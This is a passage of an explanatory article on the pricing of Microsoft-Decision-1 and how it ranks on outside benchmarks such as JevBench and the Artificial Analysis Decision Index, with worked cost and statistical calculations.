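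The bill for tokens also leaves out the cost of mistakes. If a misrouted support ticket costs a company $10 and 1,000 routing decisions cost about 4 cents, a more accurate model that costs 100 times as much would still save money by making one fewer mistake per 1,000 tickets.

### One two-hundredth of the cost of GPT-6 Sol

Microsoft said that sorting the Xbox feedback cost one two-hundredth of what GPT-6 Sol would have cost. Neither Pogorelec nor 鲍 reports the prices or token counts behind this ratio. It depends on how much GPT-6 Sol wrote:

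ratio = (n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out) / (n_in × $0.042)

Here n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and p_in and p_out are GPT-6 Sol's prices per million tokens.

A comment and a list of categories might take 500 input tokens. If GPT-6 Sol took about 1.2 seconds per comment, as the reported speedup suggests, it wrote roughly 50 tokens for each. The table shows the cost ratio for that length and for a longer answer at three possible prices. All three assume that output tokens cost six times as much as input tokens, a multiple between those of Claude Haiku 5.5 (five) and GPT-5 nano (eight).

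| Assumed price of GPT-6 Sol per million tokens (input / output) | 50 output tokens | 200 output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 / $6 | 38 times | 81 times |
| $2.50 / $15 | 95 times | 202 times |
| $5 / $30 | 190 times | 405 times |

A ratio of 200 is therefore possible, but it requires either a fairly high price or a fairly long answer. 鲍's article gives the cost as about 200 times lower in the text but a few dozen times lower in a chart caption. The caption's figure would fit the lower prices in the table.

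In a broader comparison, Kim and Qardahji estimated the cost of judging AI responses with 12 language models from each model's token use and list price. The language models cost between 5.7 and 282 times as much as Microsoft's model. The Xbox ratio is towards the upper end of this range.

The Xbox trial probably involved little money. At 500 tokens each, 10,000 comments would cost 21 cents with Microsoft's model and $42 with one 200 times as expensive. Saving $42 makes little difference to a research team, but a company with 10 million comments a month would save about $42,000 a month.

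The saving shrinks quickly if the cheap model passes difficult cases to the expensive one. Parikh calls this kind of arrangement a "decision hierarchy", by analogy with the layers of fast and slow memory in a computer. If GPT-6 Sol costs 200 times as much and has to check a fifth of the cases, the company saves a factor of

1 / (1/200 + 0.2) ≈ 4.9

compared with using GPT-6 Sol for everything. At that point, making Microsoft's model completely free would reduce the total bill by only about 2%.

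### Running an open model instead

A company could avoid the charge per token by running an open decision model itself. Willison mentions Kev, a recreation of Jev based on Qwen 3.5, which comes in versions with 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters. Liquid AI has also published the weights of d1-3B.

The main cost is then the hardware. Suppose a company rents a data-centre chip for $3 an hour and the chip sustains 400 trillion operations per second. At two operations per parameter for each token, its capacity is:

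| Model size | Tokens per hour at full load | Cost per million tokens at full load | How busy the chip must be to match $0.042 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 billion parameters | 80 million | $0.038 | 89% of the time |
| 4 billion parameters | 180 million | $0.017 | 40% of the time |

In both cases, the company needs to make about 20 decisions of 1,000 tokens every second, day and night, before renting the chip becomes cheaper than paying Microsoft. Renting the chip for a month costs about $2,160, which would buy 51 million decisions from Microsoft. Few companies have that much work for a decision model. The estimate also leaves out the salaries of the people who would maintain the system.

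A company that can collect its work and process it in one batch could rent the chip for an hour, run a four-billion-parameter model on 180 million tokens, and pay $3 instead of $7.56. Companies may also have other reasons to run their own models, such as keeping confidential data on their own computers.

### Why the price matches Jev's

Jev already cost $0.042 per million input tokens, with free output, when Willison wrote about it on 21 September, 18 days before Microsoft's launch. Karo gives the same price and links to TypeSafe's documentation. Smith also points out that the two advertised prices are the same.

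Microsoft very probably copied Jev's price, although this is an inference. Two companies with different models and hardware would be unlikely to choose exactly 4.2 cents independently. The shared request format made switching easy for developers, but a higher price would have given them a reason to stay with Jev. With equal prices, they could choose on accuracy, speed or convenience, and many large companies already buy other services from Azure.

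Jev's early popularity may have made this more urgent for Microsoft, which was competing with it. According to Karo, nearly 13% of the paying teams on Vercel's AI Gateway, which gives developers access to many companies' models, used Jev within 24 hours of its launch.

It is harder to tell whether Microsoft makes money at this price. By the estimate above, running a nine-billion-parameter model on a fully loaded rented chip costs $0.038 per million tokens, which leaves very little profit. Microsoft probably pays less than that for its own chips, and better software could process more tokens per hour, but real services are rarely busy all the time, and idle chips raise the cost per token. The November model needs less than half the October model's arithmetic per token. Microsoft kept the base price at $0.042, so if its computing costs fell too, it now keeps more of each payment.

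## How does it rank in tests that Microsoft did not run?

Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked seventh of 14 on JevBench on 10 October, the day after the model launched, according to scores reported by PyTorchKR. The ranking covers hosted decision models whose cost and response time fall within limits based on Jev's. Two models that finished above Microsoft-Decision-1 ranked below it in Microsoft's own comparison.

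| Model | JevBench capability score | Average accuracy in Microsoft's comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev | 77.1 | 82.3% |
| OpenAI Decisions | 73.5 | Below 83.5% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70.8 | 83.5% |

TypeSafe did not release the next version of Jev until 14 October, so both tests probably used the same one, Jev 1.13.

### How JevBench scores a model

Each JevBench question consists of a state and a written rubric, and the model has to answer in a fixed format. Version 1.2, from September, has 534 questions in four tiers, including a "judge" tier with some yes/no questions about whether a given answer is right. Benchmark Heaven describes this version's scoring in detail.

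| Tier | Questions | Weight | Jev 1.13.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 72 | 14% | 100.0% |
| Standard | 96 | 28% | 99.0% |
| Judge | 146 | 28% | 94.5% |
| Hard | 220 | 30% | 74.1% |

The weighted average is 90.4, which Benchmark Heaven calls Jev's Intelligence score. The hard tier accounts for about eight of the ten points that Jev lost. The overall score then combines Intelligence (I) with scores for calibration (C), speed (S) and cost (K):

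JevBench Score = (I × C × S × K)^(1/4)

The total is a geometric mean, so one weak result lowers it sharply. In September, GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest Intelligence score (97) but ranked 11th overall because its cost score was only 28.

The October result doesn't fit these rules. Jev's capability score of 77.1 matches neither its September Intelligence score of 90.4 nor its overall score of 75.4. Jev's overall score had fallen to 72.1 by 5 October, according to PyTorchKR's *Jev와 유사한 오픈소스 결정 모델에 대한 정리* (2026), a comparison of open decision models. Benchmark Heaven had probably changed the questions or the scoring by then. In the October ranking, cost and speed seem to determine only which models qualify, and capability determines the order. Microsoft's low price would then have helped it qualify for the table without adding to its score.

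It is unclear which version of JevBench produced the score of 70.8, or where the model ranks now. Competitors have released many new models since launch, so seventh place is best treated as a launch-week result.

### Could the gaps be chance?

A test with about 500 questions gives only a rough measure of accuracy. For a model that gets 75% of 534 questions right, the standard error is

√(0.75 × 0.25 / 534) ≈ 0.019

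or 1.9 percentage points. The gap between two models is less certain than either score. Its standard error is about 2.7 points if the models answer separate questions. If they answer the same ones, and exactly one of the two is right on a fifth of them, it is about 1.9 points.

| Gap | Size | In standard errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jev ahead of Microsoft's model | 6.3 points | 2.3 to 3.3 |
| OpenAI Decisions ahead of Microsoft's model | 2.7 points | 1.0 to 1.4 |

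Jev's lead is probably real, but OpenAI's could easily be luck. A different set of questions could have moved Microsoft's model up or down a few places, since models in the middle of a table often have similar scores.

These estimates assume that the capability score is roughly the percentage of about 534 questions answered correctly. But JevBench's timing figures for Microsoft's model cover only 124 requests. If the capability score also came from 124 questions, its standard error would be about 4 points, and even Jev's lead could be due to chance.

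Microsoft's model led Jev by 1.2 points in Microsoft's much larger comparison but trailed it by 6.3 on JevBench. With about 534 questions, a 7.5-point swing is probably too large to be sampling error, so the two tests must differ in what they measure.

### The Artificial Analysis Decision Index

Artificial Analysis has changed its own ranking of decision models considerably since the first version. Artificial Analysis' *Unabhängige Analyse von KI*, the German edition of its home page, lists four tests in version 1: AA-Omniscience-Decision, HLE-MultiChoice, When2Call and WildGuardTest. Each counted for a quarter of the score. Version 2, released on 8 November, dropped WildGuardTest because most models already did very well on it, and added three tests. Version 2.1 has these components:

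| Test | Task | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Paperclip | Make five decisions about each of 1,500 documents, such as résumés and invoices, and extract ten facts | 30% |
| EvalSafe-O*NET-AA | Make judgements about workplace documents | 15% |
| AA-Omniscience-Decision | Answer factual questions or decline | 15% |
| HLE-MultiChoice | Answer questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, or decline | 15% |
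| AA-Symmetry | Answer the same question in several forms | 15% |
| When2Call | Decide when an AI agent should call a tool | 10% |

TypeSafe created the benchmark behind EvalSafe-O*NET-AA, which could give Jev a small advantage if TypeSafe developed the two with similar tasks in mind.

Version 2 also introduced the Decision Score, which five of the six tests use. It depends on both the answer and the model's confidence in it:

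score = 50 × (1 + c − (p − c)²)

Here p is the probability of the chosen answer, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

| Probability of the chosen answer | Score if right | Score if wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 87.5 | 37.5 |
| 0.8 | 98 | 18 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |

A model gets the best expected score by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, stating a probability of 0.8 averages 82 points. An overconfident 0.99 averages 80.2, and an overly cautious 0.5 averages 77.5.

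The formula comes from the way companies use these models. Suppose a program acts on an answer only if its probability is above a cutoff t, and otherwise passes the question to a person. With a cutoff of 0.9, a mistake should cost nine times as much as a correct answer earns. In general, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one loses t, and a question passed to a person counts as zero. Averaging over every cutoff from 0 to 1 gives

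score = 50 + 100 × ∫₀ᵖ (c − t) dt

which equals the formula above. Artificial Analysis therefore doesn't have to choose a cutoff that might happen to suit one model.

The average score over a whole test is 50 × (1 + accuracy − Brier score), where the Brier score measures the error in the probability of the chosen answer. On AA-Paperclip, excessive confidence cancelled out the advantage in accuracy that Cloudflare's Clef had over Celeris-1.1 Decision. Artificial Analysis reports that Clef got 36% of documents right and Celeris only 24%, but their Brier scores were 0.27 and 0.15, so both had a Decision Score of 54.5.

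AA-Symmetry instead gives a question zero if the model's top choice changes from one form of the question to another. If the choice stays the same, the score falls the more its probability varies between forms. On a yes/no question, for example, a probability that ranges from 0.8 to 0.9 scores 80 out of 100.

### The leaders, and Microsoft's place

The top of the index changed completely between the November and December announcements. The December scores come from Artificial Analysis' *SubQ Snap 1.3 scores 77 on the Decision Index v2.1* (2026).

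| Date and version | Leading decision models | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 November, version 2 | Drex Max v1.1 (Nace AI) | 73 |
| | GLiDE v1.2 (Fastino Labs) | 73 |
| | Mammoth 27B (Base Labs) | 72 |
| 7 December, version 2.1 | Snap 1.3 (Subquadratic) | 77 |
| | d1.3-ultra (Liquid AI) | 76 |
| | Bison 31B (Base Labs) | 76 |

Small gaps between the top scores mean little because AA-Symmetry has only 120 base questions. Raising the score on one question from 0 to 100 adds about 0.12 points to the whole index, so eight such changes would be enough to turn a score of 76 into 77.

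Neither announcement lists Microsoft's model among the leaders or gives a score for it. Microsoft is one of 13 companies in the key to Artificial Analysis' chart of scores and costs for version 2.1. Its name was there by 17 November, a day before Microsoft announced Microsoft-Decision-1.1, so the entry was probably the October model. The model's exact rank in version 2.1 is unclear, as is its rank, if any, in the two earlier versions.

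Two language models did better than any decision model in the November results. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 77 and GPT-6 Luna scored 76, both at their highest reasoning settings. Both were much slower. GPT-6 Luna took 11.34 seconds per task, compared with 0.275 seconds for Drex Max.

### The Jev Decision Index

A third ranking, the Jev Decision Index, has a similar name but no connection with Artificial Analysis. Apolinário, a machine-learning engineer at the AI platform Hugging Face, started it as an unofficial project to find out which open model came closest to Jev. In early October it covered 70 models, all tested on the same 38 benchmarks and the same type of graphics chip, with public scoring code.

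By 19 October the index ranked 173 open reproductions and Jev itself. Microsoft's model isn't included because Microsoft doesn't publish its weights. The index is still relevant because it includes open models like the ones Microsoft chose as rivals. On 5 October, Surogate Rune 26B-A4B v3 came closest to Jev, with 57.44 points to Jev's 57.91. Microsoft's comparison included another version of Rune.

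The Stochastic Parrot's *Jev Decision Index* (2026), an audit from a machine-run news site, criticises the basis of the index's main score:

| Part of the Full score | Weight | Who can run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public benchmarks | 20% | Anyone |
| Private tests of the same skills | 50% | Only the maintainers |
| Private tasks from new domains | 30% | Only the maintainers |

Outsiders can check the arithmetic behind 80% of the score but not the questions or the answer keys.

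The private tests don't seem to change the broad order much. The Full ranking has the same winner as a ranking on public benchmarks alone, and seven of the same top ten. The typical model moves six places in a table of 174. The rank correlation between the two rankings is 0.979, where 1 means identical orders. Part of that agreement is automatic, because the public score makes up a fifth of the Full score.

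Still, 52 models in the audit moved at least ten places, and one moved 35. Jev 1.14 came 13th on the Full score and 20th on the public benchmarks. The index puts models with similar scores into shared rank groups, but the groups can also exaggerate small differences. Garas is in group seven with 58.34 points, and Wald-26B-A4B is in group eight with 58.29.

### Why first place did not carry over

The choice of tasks is the most likely reason that Microsoft's model leads one comparison and comes seventh in another. Suppose model A gets 97% of simple questions and 60% of hard ones right, while model B gets 94% and 68%. A wins by 0.8 points if simple questions make up 80% of the test, but B wins by 3.6 points if they make up 40%.

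September's JevBench gave 58% of the Intelligence weight to the judge and hard tiers. If the October test was weighted similarly, it may have exposed a weakness in Microsoft's model. Kim and Qardahji found that the model made more errors than four OpenAI language models when judging AI responses. Microsoft's 36 benchmarks also include routing and other common business tasks, on which small models often do well.

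The Artificial Analysis index gives more weight to knowledge. Two of its tests, AA-Omniscience-Decision and HLE-MultiChoice, make up 30% of the score, and both depend heavily on facts or expert reasoning that a nine-billion-parameter model may lack. A company that sorts support tickets could reasonably ignore a poor result on either test.

The scoring can also magnify small differences. AA-Paperclip counts a document as correct only if all 15 answers are right. Drex Max gets 97% of individual answers right and Claude Haiku 5.5 gets 99%, but they pass 63% and 92% of documents. If errors are independent, an accuracy of 97% leads to

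0.97¹⁵ ≈ 0.63

which matches Drex Max's result. This is the right measure for a company that has to redo an invoice after any mistake. A company that uses each answer separately would care more about the gap of two points.

Options to decline can change the order too. A model that puts all its probability on "I don't know" gets 50 points under the Decision Score, much more than it would for a confident mistake. Snap 1.2 attempted 50% of the HLE-MultiChoice questions and got 9% of the full set right. Its successor, Snap 1.3, attempted only 22% and got 2% right, but its score went up. If both versions gave every attempted answer a probability of 0.8, the scores on 100 questions would be

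Snap 1.2: (9 × 98 + 41 × 18 + 50 × 50) / 100 ≈ 41

Snap 1.3: (2 × 98 + 20 × 18 + 78 × 50) / 100 ≈ 45

Declining to answer is useful when a person or a stronger model can take over. But the newer model's success rate on the questions it did attempt also fell, from about 18% to 9%. Declining also helps on AA-Symmetry, because a model that consistently declines gives the same answer to every form of a question. This is partly why Mammoth 27B scored 96 on that test.

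A small outside test suggests that Microsoft's model is fairly good at recognising when to decline. Zinner (2026), in *When to Use Jev (and Other Decision Models)*, tested it with three other new models for the Future Shock newsletter. All four chose "none of these" every time the correct answer was missing from a simple list. Zinner then offered separate options for a missing answer and for too little information. All four recognised too little information in 12 out of 12 cases, but differed when the answer was missing:

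| Model | Correct choices when the answer was missing |
| --- | --- |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 12 of 12 |
| Clef Flash | 12 of 12 |
| Perplexity Decider | 9 of 12 |
| Clef | 4 of 12 |

The difference matters to an AI agent, which should propose new actions in one situation and gather more information in the other. With only 12 cases, a model that succeeds 78% of the time has about a 5% chance of getting all of them right. Clef fails too often for chance to explain it, but Microsoft's lead over Perplexity could be due to chance.

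Jev did better than Microsoft's model on JevBench but worse on another of Zinner's tests, in which the models had to judge whether they had enough information to apply a rule. Jev recognised only 3 of 120 answerable cases at a cutoff of 0.5. Its scores also separated answerable from unanswerable cases less reliably than those of any of the four newer models.

The way a tester writes the options can have an even larger effect. In September, Benchmark Heaven reversed "yes" and "no" for a small open model based on Qwen3.5-4B, and the model's accuracy on answer-judging questions fell from 72% to 21%. But in Microsoft's test of its own model, reversing the options never changed a decision.

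In version 2 of its index, Artificial Analysis raised the share based on private questions from 25% to 45% to make it harder to game. Readers have to trust the tester about private questions, just as they must with Microsoft's, but an independent tester has no model of its own to promote.

### Models released since October

TypeSafe announced a preview of Jev 1.14 on 14 October, five days after Microsoft's launch. The model accepts images and longer inputs. Liquid AI responded a day later with d1-ultra, which it called the best decision model in the world. 杨 (2026) reports in *TypeSafe AI 发布 Jev 1.14 决策模型一天后， 遭 Liquid AI d1-ultra 全面超车* that d1-ultra outperformed Jev 1.14 on eight types of task.

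No open model had beaten Jev on the Jev Decision Index by 5 October. Two weeks later, 12 models were more than 0.9 points ahead of Jev 1.14.

The Artificial Analysis index gives the clearest evidence that newer models have overtaken Microsoft's October model. Snap 1.3, d1.3-ultra and Bison 31B, none of which were in Microsoft's comparison, lead a table that also includes entries from Microsoft and TypeSafe. The three are almost level even on the index's accuracy-based measures, which give no credit for calibration, with Snap and d1.3-ultra at 64 and Bison at 63.

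Snap has improved especially fast, from 68 points for version 1.1 to 73 for version 1.2 and 77 for version 1.3. Its list price of $0.04 per million input tokens is slightly below Microsoft's, and it can take in 384,000 tokens at once, almost 12 times as many as Microsoft-Decision-1. A developer choosing a model in December therefore has good reason to test at least one of these newer models alongside Microsoft's.
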